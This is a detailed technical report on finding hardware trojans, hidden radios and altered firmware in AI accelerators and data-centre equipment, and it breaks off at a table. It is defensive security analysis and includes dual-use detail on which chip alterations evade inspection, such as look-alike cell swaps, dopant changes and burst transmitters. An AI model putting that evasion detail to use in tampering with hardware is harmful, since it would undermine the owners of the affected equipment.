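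No two transistors come out exactly alike, so chips with the same design differ in speed and power consumption. This manufacturing variation can hide the effect of a small added circuit.

Suppose clean copies of a security chip with 20,000 cells draw 20 milliwatts on average, with a standard deviation of 3%, or 0.6 milliwatts. Someone adds 200 cells, which draw another 0.2 milliwatts. The examiners flag any chip that draws more than three standard deviations above the clean average. About 0.13% of clean chips would exceed that limit by chance. Only about 0.38% of altered chips would exceed it, so the test would miss more than 99% of them.

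A small electromagnetic probe can make detection more likely by measuring one region at a time. If the added circuit sits in a region that normally draws 1 milliwatt, it increases the power there by 20%. Even if the power of such regions varies from chip to chip with a standard deviation of 5%, the increase is four standard deviations, and the same three-standard-deviation limit would catch 84% of the altered chips.

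In an accelerator, the same circuit is much harder to see. If a GPU has 10 billion cells and draws 1,000 watts, 200 extra cells might draw 20 millionths of a watt. A 3% variation is 30 watts, 1.5 million times as much. Even if a probe covered only a thousandth of the chip, the normal variation would still be about 2,500 times larger than the added circuit's power. Repeating the measurement doesn't solve this, because averaging removes equipment noise but not the real differences between chips.

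Timing measurements avoid some of this dilution. An added cell slows only the signals it touches, however large the rest of the chip is. Examiners can measure the delay by raising the clock speed until a particular path through the circuit fails. But an extra delay of 2 picoseconds would be hard to see on a path whose delay normally varies by 15 picoseconds. Examiners also need the design to know which paths to test.

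Relying on a golden reference is another weakness. Knechtel and colleagues note that testers cannot assume a clean chip exists when they suspect the foundry. If the foundry has altered every chip, comparing them with one another will reveal no outliers. Some methods group chips by their power measurements without a reference, but Hasan and colleagues explain in *COVERT* that these methods still need design information to choose the test inputs.

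A GPU contains many copies of the same processing core, so examiners can compare the copies within one chip. This cancels out variation between chips but not variation across a single chip, and it can only find differences between the copies.

Buyers can also compare a chip with its own earlier measurements. A company that measures each accelerator on arrival could repeat the measurement under the same conditions after a repair, to check that it got the same chip back. Manufacturing variation helps here because it makes each chip easier to recognise. This would reveal a swapped chip but not a trojan that was there from the start.

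### Light and impedance

Newer methods are designed to detect a trojan while it is inactive. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so examiners can scan a laser across the back of a running chip and measure the reflection, which depends slightly on the electrical state of the transistors. In 2021, researchers in Berlin and Worcester showed that varying the supply voltage makes even idle circuits visible this way. They detected small changes to the logic and wiring of FPGAs made on a 28-nanometre process.

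Optical microscopes cannot distinguish the individual transistors of a current accelerator. At a wavelength of 1.3 micrometres, an ordinary microscope lens can resolve details of about 1 micrometre, and a special lens in contact with the silicon can resolve about 0.2. A Rubin GPU has around 200 transistors per square micrometre, so even the better lens would blur several together. Examiners also have to remove the GPU's cooling plate and lid, cool the chip another way, and know from the design what the image should look like. On Intel's 18A process, power wiring covers the back of the chip and largely blocks the view.

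Impedance methods send high-frequency signals into a chip's power supply lines and measure the reflections, which change slightly if someone has added or moved circuitry. Researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute reported in 2023 that they could detect trojans in 28-nanometre FPGAs this way and distinguish them from manufacturing variation.

FPGAs are easier to test because researchers can load the clean and altered circuits into the same chip and compare them directly. They can't do that with a change that a foundry has built into a GPU. A GPU's package also contains capacitors that steady its power supply, and these can mask small changes in the chip. There appears to be no published demonstration of either method on a current data-centre accelerator. To find a small change made at the foundry, examiners will probably have to destroy some of the chips and compare electron-microscope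 images of them with the design.

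## Taking chips apart and comparing them with their design

Even a trojan that stays inactive takes up space, so examiners can look for it by photographing an opened chip with an electron microscope and comparing each cell with the layout file. They need access to the layout file, a specialised laboratory and at least one chip they are willing to destroy.

### From package to flagged cells

A chip's transistors lie in a thin layer on a slab of silicon. A dozen or more layers of wiring sit above them, and small metal plugs called vias connect each layer to the next. In a data-centre GPU the silicon is mounted face down, so removing the cooling plate and lid exposes the back of the slab.

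Analysts then grind the chip's silicon down from the back. In *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*, Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues thinned a smart-card chip to between 1 and 2 micrometres, thin enough for an electron microscope's beam to reach the transistor layer through the remaining silicon. Other laboratories dissolve the rest of the silicon and photograph the undersides of the lowest vias. Both methods expose every cell on the chip after a single preparation.

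A scanning electron microscope sweeps a narrow beam of electrons across the surface and measures one point at a time. Each image covers a tiny patch, so software stitches thousands of them into one picture. To align the picture with the layout, the software must flip it, because the examiners are looking from behind, rotate it and correct small distortions from the stitching. It can then cut out the image of each cell and check whether it looks like the type of cell the layout shows there. An engineer looks at every cell the software flags, because most flags are caused by dust, scratches or blurred images.

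This comparison can miss a change that affects only the wiring. To find one, examiners have to strip the chip one layer at a time, photograph each layer, and use software to turn the images into shapes and then into a netlist. They can then compare the shapes and the netlist with the designer's files. Vashistha and colleagues estimate that this full reconstruction takes months and 50 to 100 chips, because a laboratory ruins many while working out how to strip them cleanly. They estimate that their own method takes hours and needs one chip. Kimura argues in *Tools and Techniques Toward Integrated Circuit Trust and Assurance* that preparing and imaging the chip are probably the most critical stages, because mistakes in them carry through to the reconstructed design.

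### Forty planted changes

Puschner and colleagues ran the most complete public test of cell-by-cell comparison. They examined four chips, made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes, that one of the researchers had designed and ordered from foundries during his doctoral work. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), the researchers couldn't build trojans into finished chips, so they altered the layout files instead. A red team made ten changes to each layout at random positions. A blue team then had to find the differences between the altered layouts and the chips without being told what had changed or where.

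Four changes on each chip imitated added logic. The gaps between working cells contain filler cells, which do nothing and are an obvious place for a foundry to put extra circuitry. Unlike working cells, filler cells have no vias, so the blue team's software looked for vias wherever the layout showed filler.

The other six changes imitated logic replacement, in which one working cell takes the place of another. The software compared each cell with a template for its type, taken from images of the same chip.

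| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The software took no more than five hours per chip. It raised 517 false alarms in total, 161 of them caused by debris or dust. Ruhr University Bochum rounds the total to 500 and compares that with "more than 1.5 million" cells, but the cell counts in the table add up to 3.4 million. The smaller number may leave out filler cells, but neither source explains the difference.

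Even on the 28-nanometre chip, only about one cell in 4,000 raised a false alarm. At that rate, a design with 10 billion gates would produce about 2.5 million false alarms. At a minute each, one engineer would need about 20 years of full-time work to check them, and a team of 40 could finish in six months. With the XGBoost detector that Whitten and colleagues tried on design files, one engineer would need about 400 years.

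The result for added cells is more reassuring, because a foundry usually has to add logic to insert a new function. On the smallest chip, examiners detected three of the six replaced cells, but the sample is so small that the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Examiners would also have several chances to notice a trojan made of several replaced cells. If they had an independent 50% chance of spotting each cell, they would miss every cell of a ten-cell trojan only about once in 1,000 attempts. But the red team placed its changes at random, and a real attacker would choose the changes that are hardest to see.

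### Smaller features or poorer images

The misses at 28 nanometres have two possible explanations. The images were noisier than those of the older chips, and Ruhr University Bochum says one hair or speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. A cleaner room and a better microscope would fix that. The other possibility is that cells made on newer processes look more alike, in which case better equipment wouldn't help much.

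The researchers had published their images, and in March 2026 another group reanalysed them to distinguish between the two explanations. Its software recorded only the positions of the vias in each cell. For each type of cell, it combined up to 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. Dust rarely lands in the same place on different cells, so this removed most of the noise.

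With these cleaner patterns, the group found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first analysis had missed. Noise and imperfect software can explain those three misses. False alarms for replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip fell from 343 to 91. The method did badly on the 65-nanometre chip, where it mistook bright spots for vias and raised more than 5,000 false alarms, compared with six for the original software. Using both methods together therefore seems sensible.

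The group also found that some cells with different functions have identical via patterns, a problem that better images will not solve. It compared cells of the same width but different function and scored how closely their via patterns matched, from 0 (no match) to 1 (identical). The average was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older processes but 0.50 at 28 nanometres. Five pairs of cells had identical patterns at 28 nanometres, compared with one pair each at 90 and 40 nanometres and none at 65 nanometres, where the closest pair scored 0.97.

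Both explanations are partly right. Poor images made the random changes harder to find, but an attacker who swapped only look-alike cells could escape this kind of inspection even if the images were perfect. The group showed that swapping two or three such cells was enough to disable a basic security check in two processor layouts, neither of which it manufactured.

Designers can fix this problem before manufacture. The group redesigned its 28-nanometre processor without the nine types of cell that looked identical to another type, which increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power consumption by 0.022%. A foundry could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer match the cell shown in that position in the layout. Accelerators already in service cannot be corrected this way.

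The group expects look-alike cells to become more common on newer processes. This is plausible because smaller cells have to fit a stricter grid, but the evidence covers only one set of cells per process and no process smaller than 28 nanometres. Rubin uses a 3-nanometre process, which is several generations newer.

### Stripping newer chips

Laboratories can already expose the layers of much newer chips than the ones examined in Bochum. DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025) describe their method for a 10-nanometre chip in *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*. Most of the researchers work for Varioscale, which makes equipment for this kind of work.

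The operators first grind the silicon to less than 5 micrometres thick and use an electron microscope to map its wells, the areas where added impurities determine the type of transistor. A gas then dissolves the silicon, along with the transistors. Next, a broad beam of argon ions wears away the wiring from below. Copper and glass normally wear away at different speeds, which would leave the surface uneven, but a little water vapour evens out the speeds. Each material gives off ultraviolet light of its own wavelength under the beam, so the operators can tell when they have reached the next layer.

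The resulting images show individual vias in the chip's memory cells. However, the stitched image in the article covers only about 64 by 50 micrometres, and imaging one layer of an 800-square-millimetre chip would take about 250,000 images of that size. On the second layer of copper wiring, brightness varied from wire to wire, which made the wires difficult or impossible for conventional software to trace. Early attempts to trace them with machine learning went better. Some material also remained over the capacitors because they held an electric charge that weakened the beam's effect.

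Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells a competing machine, advertises automated stripping of 7- and 5-nanometre logic chips. Its example covers an area 200 micrometres square, or one 20,000th of an 800-square-millimetre chip. These examples suggest that examiners could strip selected parts of a modern accelerator, but they don't show that anyone can strip a complete one cleanly enough to check every cell.

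Image analysis is improving too. In *DEEP-LENS*, Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2026) used acid to expose the transistor layer of a microprocessor from a small internet-connected device, then trained a diffusion model (the technique behind many image generators) to turn noisy microscope images into clean outlines. To imitate tampering, they added and removed shapes in the reference layout. The software found about 91% of the shapes that were only in the chip and at least 97% of those that were only in the layout. Segment Anything, a general-purpose model from Meta, traced the outlines much less accurately.

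The images covered a square about 156 micrometres across, less than 0.2% of the chip, and each pixel was 23 nanometres wide. At that scale, the smallest simulated change was about half a square micrometre, an area that contains around 100 transistors in a Rubin GPU. The paper gives no count of false alarms. Maitra and colleagues say their process is "easily scalable" to 16-, 7- and 2-nanometre chips, but they did not test any.

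### Fifty-one years per layer

The biggest practical obstacle to examining accelerators this way is imaging time, which is the number of pixels multiplied by the time the beam spends on each one. To see the smallest features of a 14-nanometre chip, examiners need pixels about 1 nanometre wide, and a typical beam spends about 2 microseconds on each.

A square millimetre contains a trillion pixels one nanometre wide, which take 2 million seconds, or 23 days, to image. One layer of an 800-square-millimetre chip, close to the largest that a foundry can print in one piece, takes 1.6 billion seconds, or about 51 years. Overlap between neighbouring images could add another quarter to that time. At one byte per pixel, the images of that layer would fill 800 terabytes, not counting overlap. A Rubin GPU has two processor chips of roughly this size.

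Doubling the width of a pixel cuts the imaging time and the amount of data to a quarter. Microscopes with many beams also save time, because each beam images a different patch at the same time. DiBattista and colleagues used one made by Zeiss, which sells a model with 61 beams. The table gives the time to image one layer of an 800-square-millimetre chip at 2 microseconds per pixel, assuming 61 beams are exactly 61 times as fast as one.

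| Pixel width | Data per layer | One beam | 61 beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nanometre | 800 terabytes | 51 years | 10 months |
| 2 nanometres | 200 terabytes | 13 years | 11 weeks |
| 5 nanometres | 32 terabytes | 2 years | 12 days |
| 10 nanometres | 8 terabytes | 6 months | 3 days |

The experience in Bochum fits this range. The microscope there took 36 hours to image slightly less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. At that rate, it would need about 3.4 years to image 800 square millimetres.

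How far down the table examiners can go depends on what they need to see. On a 3-nanometre process, neighbouring transistor gates are roughly 50 nanometres apart. At 5 nanometres per pixel, that is about ten pixels, which might be enough to tell whether a filler cell contains vias but probably not to distinguish two similar cells. At 10 nanometres per pixel, the finest wires would merge.

The beam can also move faster, but this makes the images noisier. Vashistha and colleagues timed 16 combinations of speed and magnification on a chip 1.5 millimetres square. The scans took between six seconds and 265 hours, but the fastest, widest ones were useless for finding changes. The team chose a compromise that still produced some false alarms from noise. They removed most of these by ignoring spots only a few pixels wide.

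Another way to save time is to photograph fewer layers. A full reconstruction of an advanced chip might need images of 30 layers, counting the vias between the wiring layers. Photographing them all at the finest setting would take one beam 1,500 years, though the true figure would be lower because the upper layers have much wider wires and need fewer pixels. Photographing only the transistor layer avoids nearly all of this work and still reveals added cells, which is why the Bochum researchers did it.

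Examiners can also photograph only part of the chip. Photographing 1% of it at 1 nanometre per pixel would take a single beam six months, or 61 beams three days. A randomly chosen 1% would have only a 1% chance of including a trojan that sits in one small spot, so it makes more sense to photograph the blocks that store keys or send data out of the chip, together with any filler large enough to hold a useful circuit. A trojan could still sit elsewhere and reach those blocks through a long wire, but the examiners might then notice the connection.

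IARPA funded the work on 10-nanometre chips through a programme called RAVEN. Its target was to image all the layers of a square centimetre of chip in 25 days. An 800-square-millimetre chip has eight times that area, so a laboratory that met the target would need about 200 days to image it. A government or a large AI company could afford this, but 200 days would be too long to hold up a delivery of racks.

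### Looking inside with X-rays

X-rays pass through silicon, so they can in principle show every layer of a chip without any layers being removed. The sharpest method is ptychography, in which a narrow X-ray beam scans the chip in overlapping spots and a computer reconstructs the structure from how the rays scatter. Repeating the scan from many angles produces a three-dimensional image. The beam has to come from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building.

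In 2017, researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland used this method on part of an Intel processor made on a 22-nanometre process and resolved details as small as 14.6 nanometres. But they first had to cut out a pillar about 10 micrometres wide, which destroyed the chip. In 2019 they avoided the cutting by tilting and turning a flat chip in the beam. They imaged a circle 40 micrometres across on a chip made on a 16-nanometre process, with a resolution of about 19 nanometres. If the wiring is 10 micrometres thick, that circle contains about 13,000 cubic micrometres of circuitry. An 800-square-millimetre chip has more than 600,000 times the circle's area.

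By 2024 the same institute had improved the resolution to about 4 nanometres, which is sharp enough to see the wiring of advanced chips, but again only on a sample a few micrometres wide. DiBattista and colleagues judge that the features on modern chips are often too small, and the layers too numerous, for X-ray techniques.

"Non-destructive" can also be misleading. The chip in the 2019 experiment stayed in one piece, but the researchers had to take it out of its package and thin it, and intense X-rays can damage transistors. A working GPU scanned at this resolution is therefore unlikely to be fit to go back into its server. Ordinary industrial X-ray machines are gentler and can examine a whole package. They can't resolve transistors, but they might reveal an extra piece of silicon beside the memory.

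### Whose layout is it?

Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is free of backdoors, since a chip made from a malicious layout would still match it. Reviewers therefore have to check the design before the chip is imaged, and both checks have to use the same file. Otherwise, an owner could give the reviewers a clean layout and the microscopists the one the foundry used. To prevent this, the reviewers can record a hash of the file they searched, and the microscopists can check their file against it before they start.

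The designer also has to be willing to share the file, and NVIDIA has strong reasons not to. The designer could leave out the wiring, because the Bochum method's software needs only the position and type of each cell from the file and takes its templates from the chip itself. The cell data is still sensitive, so the comparison, like a design review, might have to happen at the designer's premises, with the inspector's own microscope operators present.

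Examiners who have no layout can compare one chip with another. Vashistha and colleagues did this because they had no layout for their smart card. They treated slow, high-quality images as the golden reference and searched for differences in faster images that they had edited to imitate trojans. Like electrical fingerprinting, comparing chips could reveal a few altered ones but not a trojan that they all share.

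Honest foundries also change the design. They add metal shapes that aren't part of the circuit to keep each layer flat, and Vashistha and colleagues note that foundries may reroute wires, add or remove contacts, and sometimes move or resize cells to increase the share of working chips. The designer needs a complete list of these edits before the comparison begins, or the examiners will have to investigate thousands of innocent differences. An undocumented edit is suspicious, but it could also result from poor record-keeping.

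Buyers have to infer from a destroyed chip what the others contain. That inference is fairly strong for chips printed with the same masks, but weaker if the foundry could have used a second set of masks for a particular customer's wafers. How many chips to destroy depends on how seriously the buyer takes that possibility.

### Changes without a visible shape

Some changes leave every cell, via and wire where the layout puts them, so an ordinary comparison of shapes would not find them. Transistors work because manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon. In 2013, academic researchers showed that altering only the dopants in a few transistors could make the output of a random-number generator much easier to guess, while the generator still passed its standard tests. Encryption keys often come from such generators.

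In 2014, researchers in Japan showed that an electron microscope could reveal changes to a chip's dopants, which had seemed impossible to detect by inspection. The beam charges the surface, and areas with different dopants hold different amounts of charge, so they appear brighter or darker. DiBattista and colleagues use the same effect, called voltage contrast, to map the wells of their 10-nanometre chip.

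Examiners have to plan for mapping the dopants, because the Bochum procedure etches away the silicon, and the dopants with it, before taking any pictures. They would have to map the dopants first or use a second chip. A map of the wells also shows areas much larger than the doped regions of a single transistor, and no one appears to have publicly demonstrated that they can check those smaller regions across a whole chip made on a current process.

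Besides changing dopants, a foundry could alter a chip without adding to it by making a wire slightly too thin, so that it fails early. Vashistha and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect this, but it would sabotage the chip rather than give it a way to communicate. A hidden communication function has to collect data and send it somewhere, so the foundry will have to add cells that a microscope can see, unless the chip already contains most of the necessary circuitry.

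## Searching servers and rooms for added parts and radios

Someone who alters a server after its chips are made has to add something much larger than a standard cell, such as a chip, a battery or an antenna. Examiners can look for these parts with cameras and ordinary X-ray machines, and they can usually return the server to use afterwards.

### The typewriters in Moscow

The best-documented search of this kind is Project GUNMAN, in which the NSA looked for Soviet bugs in equipment from the US embassy in Moscow. In *Learning from the Enemy*, the NSA historian Maneki (2012) traces the project to August 1983, when the agency learned that a friendly government had found a bug in equipment at its own embassy. NSA analysts examined that bug and concluded that only the best-trained technicians would normally find bugs by taking equipment apart and looking inside.

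The NSA decided to replace the Moscow embassy's electronic equipment and examine the old machines in the United States. President Reagan approved the plan in February 1984, and the staff had 100 days to replace everything. The embassy had no central inventory, and its diagrams often didn't match the machines that suppliers had delivered. About 10 tons of equipment went in and 11 tons came out, roughly the weight of seven DGX GB200 racks.

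About 25 people searched the returned equipment, six days a week. They inspected each item, X-rayed it and compared the images with known standards. They started with the cipher machines, where many of them expected to find a bug. On the evening of 23 July, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM typewriter. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw circuits he couldn't account for.

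The next morning, engineers argued over whether the extra circuits were a bug, since some typewriters had memory that might explain them. They were convinced it was a bug because the circuits were inside a metal bar that looked solid. The device sensed the movements of the typing mechanism and sent the text out by radio.

Six of the 44 typewriters in the shipment contained bugs. The NSA had been able to buy only 50 of the 250 replacement typewriters it needed, so many of the embassy's machines had stayed behind. Inspectors later found seven more bugged typewriters among them and another three at the consulate in Leningrad. The earliest of the 16 had arrived in 1976.

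The search used 10,000 sheets of X-ray film when Polaroid made only about 3,000 a year. One analyst had discouraged using so many, but Maneki reports that there was no other way to see the bug. The technician who found it said he was lucky and could easily have missed it after looking at so many X-rays.

An American technician X-rayed typewriters at the embassy in 1978 and found nothing. He assumed that a bug would draw power from the typewriter, so he checked only the motor, the switch and a capacitor. Maneki explains that the bugs ran on batteries at the time, although by her dates one mains-powered model had arrived in November 1977. Inspectors also found an antenna in the embassy's chimney in 1978, but nobody worked out what it was for.

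### Inspecting a delivered server

In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection and tamper detection of components. There is little published evidence on how well such inspections work. The NIST report *5G Hardware Supply Chain Security Through Physical Measurements* (Booth, Dowell and colleagues, 2022) recommends making standard test articles, which are specimens with known alterations, so that laboratories can measure and compare their detection rates.

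There also appear to be no published figures for how long it takes to inspect an AI server. The times in the table are rough estimates for two trained people examining one compute tray, with a clean tray to compare it against.

| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging and seals | Careless opening in transit | Skilled resealing; anything added at the factory | 15 minutes |
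| Weight and parts list | Bulky additions; swapped modules | Parts that weigh a gram or less | 1 hour |
| Visual comparison | Extra chips, wires and fresh solder | Anything under a chip, inside a connector or within the board | 1 day |
| X-ray | Hidden chips, wires and batteries | Altered circuits inside a normal-looking chip; parts behind thick metal | Half a day, or several days in fine detail |
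| Electrical measurement | Taps on data lines | Small parts attached only to the power supply | 1–2 days |
| Radio survey | Active transmitters | Silent transmitters; devices that only receive | 1 day to several weeks |

The NSA sealed the replacement equipment in plastic bags that nobody in the Soviet Union could copy, put microscopic marks on the staples, and fitted the trailers with light sensors that recorded when anyone opened the door. As far as the agency knows, nobody interfered with the shipment. But the NSA's own interdiction teams have shown that a state can open a parcel and repackage it, so intact seals aren't a reason to skip the later steps. Customers can also defeat the protection themselves. In 1984 an NSA chemist visited a Navy ship where the man in charge of secret keys had taken them all out of their tamper-proof canister.

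Weighing a tray is quick but misses small parts. Suppose a tray weighs 30 kilograms, and clean trays differ by up to 20 grams because of leftover coolant and thermal paste. A 60-gram cellular modem with a battery would stand out, but a half-gram radio chip would not. Weighing fans, power supplies and cables separately makes the comparison more sensitive. The examiners also check serial numbers and count the parts, but a buyer's parts list normally covers just the replaceable modules. Only the manufacturer has the full list of components on each board.

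For the visual comparison, the examiners remove the cold plates and covers, photograph both sides of every board, and use software to highlight differences from the reference. Most differences will be innocent, because manufacturers switch between suppliers of capacitors and other small parts and revise boards without changing the product's name. The reference therefore must be the same revision, and the manufacturer must be willing to explain what changed. As with chips, the comparison will miss an added part if the reference has it too.

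X-rays show parts hidden by covers and chips. Pixels 25 micrometres wide are small enough to show an unexpected chip inside a connector. At that resolution, an image of a board 40 centimetres square has 256 million pixels, so a detector with 9 million pixels needs about 28 exposures, which take a few minutes at 5 seconds each. Pixels 5 micrometres wide would show finer wires but require about 710 exposures, which take about an hour.

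A server board can have more than 20 layers of copper, and their shadows overlap in a flat X-ray image. Separating them takes a three-dimensional scan, with perhaps 500 views at each position. At one second per view, scanning the whole board at the finer setting would take about four days, so examiners would normally do a three-dimensional scan only of areas that look odd. They should still X-ray everything at the coarser setting, including cables, connectors and power supplies, since the technician in 1978 missed the bugs by deciding in advance where they would be. The transformers and heat sinks in a power supply block much of the view, so it may be easier to take the supply apart.

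Electrical measurements can show that something is attached to a wire even if the wire looks normal. The examiners send a fast pulse down a data line and record the reflections. Anything attached to the line changes its impedance (its resistance to a changing signal) at that point, which reflects part of the pulse. Signals travel about 15 centimetres per nanosecond in a circuit board, so a pulse that rises in 20 picoseconds can locate a change to within about 1.5 millimetres. Connectors and bends also cause reflections, so the examiners compare the results with those from a clean board.

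Power lines are harder to check. A supply line might have 1,000 microfarads of capacitors attached, and normal variation of 10% amounts to 100 microfarads. An added chip that contributes 0.1 microfarads changes the total by only a thousandth of that variation. Testing at higher frequencies helps because the large capacitors stop dominating the measurement, but it could still miss a small part that draws power without touching a data line. Such a part would, however, have no direct access to the data.

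### Listening for transmitters

People who search offices for bugs often use a non-linear junction detector. It sends out a radio signal and checks for echoes at two or three times the original frequency, which semiconductors produce even when switched off. Plaster and timber contain no semiconductors, so such an echo from a wall is suspicious, although corroded metal can also cause one.

Inside a server, every chip produces an echo, and the detector can't distinguish an added chip from the hundreds that belong there. It is still useful for checking the room, especially before the racks arrive, and plain cables that should contain only copper. An empty room is worth searching carefully. The Soviets put so many bugs into a new American embassy building in Moscow, begun in 1979, that the US government eventually rejected it.

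In a radio survey, examiners instead listen for signals that a device is sending. They use a shielded room to keep out phone and television signals, and first record the room without the server. They then record the server unplugged, plugged in but switched off, idle, and running a heavy workload. Any signal from the unplugged server suggests a hidden battery. Plugging it in starts the BMC and could also power an added part. The workload might activate a device that transmits only when there is data to steal, but it also makes the server's own circuits emit much more radio noise, so a faint signal may be detectable only by comparison with a clean server under the same load.

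A survey can't detect a transmitter that stays silent throughout. Suppose a hidden radio sends one very short burst an hour, and a scanning receiver spends 1% of its time on the right frequency. The receiver has about a 1% chance of catching each burst and a 21% chance of catching at least one in 24 hours. A receiver that records every frequency continuously would catch the first burst. But if the radio transmits once a week, even that receiver has a one-in-seven chance during a one-day survey, and it has no chance if the radio is waiting for a command that never arrives.

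American inspectors in Moscow struggled for decades to find bugs that transmitted only some of the time. In 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador a carved wooden seal, which hung in the ambassador's residence until 1952. It contained a microphone that nobody could detect unless it was in use. Soviet bugs hidden in typewriters transmitted in bursts too brief for the inspectors' spectrum analysers, many of which dated from the 1950s, and Soviet operators could switch the bugs off by remote control during a sweep. The Soviets also designed these bugs with the Americans' detectors in mind.

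According to Maneki, newer analysers with memory might have found the bugs, but only if someone happened to be using the typewriter, with its bug switched on, while the analyser was tuned to the right range. X-rays worked because they can reveal a device even when it isn't transmitting. This is a good reason to inspect a server physically before surveying it for radio signals, and to treat a radio survey that finds nothing as weak evidence that no transmitter is present.

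### Radios in inverters, roadside equipment and cranes

Reports of undeclared radios have become common in other industries, but the evidence for them is uneven. The most widely repeated report is about inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels or batteries into alternating current. In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts who dismantle grid equipment had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. According to TechCentral's version, they had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Reuters relied on two unnamed people and couldn't determine how many products the experts had examined. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo".

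The US Department of Energy then had its laboratories inspect about 30 inverters. Groom, who saw the report for Reuters, wrote in February 2026 that two differed from their official documents and that the department judged both differences unintentional and harmless. The department found "no definitive evidence" of malicious wireless functions.

This makes widespread tampering less likely but doesn't disprove the original story. Even if the 30 inverters were a random sample and none contained a malicious device, up to about 10% of all such inverters could still contain one. The department shared its report with some energy companies but did not publish it, so outsiders can't check which models it covered or how the laboratories searched them. The published accounts of the inspection also mention only inverters, while the claim about cellular radios concerned batteries.

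pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) recounts the department's explanation for missing paperwork, which is that "as built" documents often list only the communication features that someone has activated. An inventory compiled from these documents may therefore miss a radio that an inverter's maker installed openly. Manufacturers may also keep remote access for warranty or safety reasons, which contracts often specify.

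A similar report from Denmark also became less alarming. The trade group Green Power Denmark said in May 2025 that someone had found unexplained components in imported equipment for the energy network. In June the group ruled out any link with the American inverter reports and said the equipment wasn't solar technology.

The warning about roadside equipment seems to rest largely on the same reports. In August 2025, the US Federal Highway Administration told transport agencies that undocumented cellular radios had been found in foreign-made inverters and battery systems of the kind that power signs, cameras and weather stations. TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025), a Reuters story, quotes the transport department saying the advisory summarised "public and unclassified reporting". The advisory recommended scanning equipment for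 unexpected signals and removing undocumented radios, but agencies would also need to open some of the equipment to find radios that were not transmitting during the scan.

Official warnings can continue after the evidence for them has weakened. The US rail regulator, the FRA, repeated the inverter claims in its *Railroad Operating Technology Cybersecurity Safety Alert 2026-01* (2026), citing news coverage and a 2024 Energy Department report on batteries. The alert came out nine days after the date on the newer inverter analysis but doesn't mention it.

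The evidence of undeclared equipment is better for port cranes. In 2024, committees of the US House of Representatives disclosed that cranes made by ZPMC, a company controlled by the Chinese government, had cellular modems on them. The U.S. Coast Guard estimates that ZPMC makes about 80% of the cranes that load and unload container ships in American ports. According to the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the modems were not part of any existing contract between the ports and ZPMC, and investigators couldn't establish when or why they were installed. Some port employees believed the modems were for maintenance, monitoring or collecting usage data.

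By mid-2024, Coast Guard teams had examined more than 92 ZPMC cranes, according to the US Maritime Administration, MARAD (2024). The Coast Guard later reported that its teams had seen no active malicious activity. Before that report, a Coast Guard admiral, John Vann, had told Congress that inspectors had found no malware or "trojan horse type software". The Maritime Executive's *Ports Provide Context Refuting Overblown Reports of Chinese Spy Cranes* reports that the ports' trade association quoted his testimony. But these findings concern software and activity, and they don't explain what the modems were for. Vann also considered the cranes' built-in remote features vulnerable, and a 2026 MARAD advisory repeats that concern.

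Regulators have started to restrict remote connections without waiting for proof of sabotage. In July 2026 the FCC (2026), which approves radio equipment in the United States, stopped approving new foreign-made inverters unless they receive an exemption. The government cited dependence on foreign suppliers and the risk that someone could use the inverters' remote connections to switch them off or collect data. In August the FCC narrowed the rule to inverters that work in parallel with the public grid and contain, or can accept, a part for remote communication. The rule aims to protect the grid, so it generally wouldn't cover a data centre's backup power system that can't feed the grid.

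### Power and cooling equipment

A data centre has a lot of equipment like this, including inverters and large batteries in its backup power systems, and chillers, pumps and power shelves with controllers that may accept remote connections. FRA advises railways to treat inverters and battery management systems as networked equipment rather than "passive appliances", which is sensible for data centres too. In *CISA and the FBI Warn Of Attacks against Industrial Refrigeration Controllers*, Paganini (2026) reports a November warning from the US cybersecurity agency and the FBI about attacks on cooling controllers, though the warning isn't about hidden radios.

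A modem in a battery cabinet can send any data passed to it out of the building, and it might let an outsider cut the power. It can't read a model's weights itself, but the owner of an isolated site should still remove it, even if the maker installed it for maintenance.

Most of this equipment is too large for a machine that X-rays circuit boards. Examiners can instead open the cabinets, trace every antenna and unexplained cable, and take out the control boards to X-ray them separately. The best time to do this is before installation, because switching off a chiller later would mean switching off the servers too. Maintenance contractors may later replace a controller or add a modem, so the examiners should photograph the inside of each cabinet and compare it with the photographs after every visit.

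## Checking the firmware

An intruder can alter firmware without adding any hardware, so a server can pass a thorough physical search and still run the intruder's code. Guo and Tomlinson consider firmware attacks among the most serious threats to an AI data centre. Examiners have to find every device that runs firmware, determine what code each one has loaded, and judge whether that code is harmless.

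### Where the firmware sits

Each compute tray in a DGX GB200 rack has four accelerators, two host processors, six network cards, five drives and a BMC. Each of these 18 devices runs its own firmware, so the rack's 18 compute trays contain 324 devices with firmware. The switches, power shelves and smaller controllers add more.

| Device | What its firmware does | Can it reach a network without the operating system? |
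|---|---|---|
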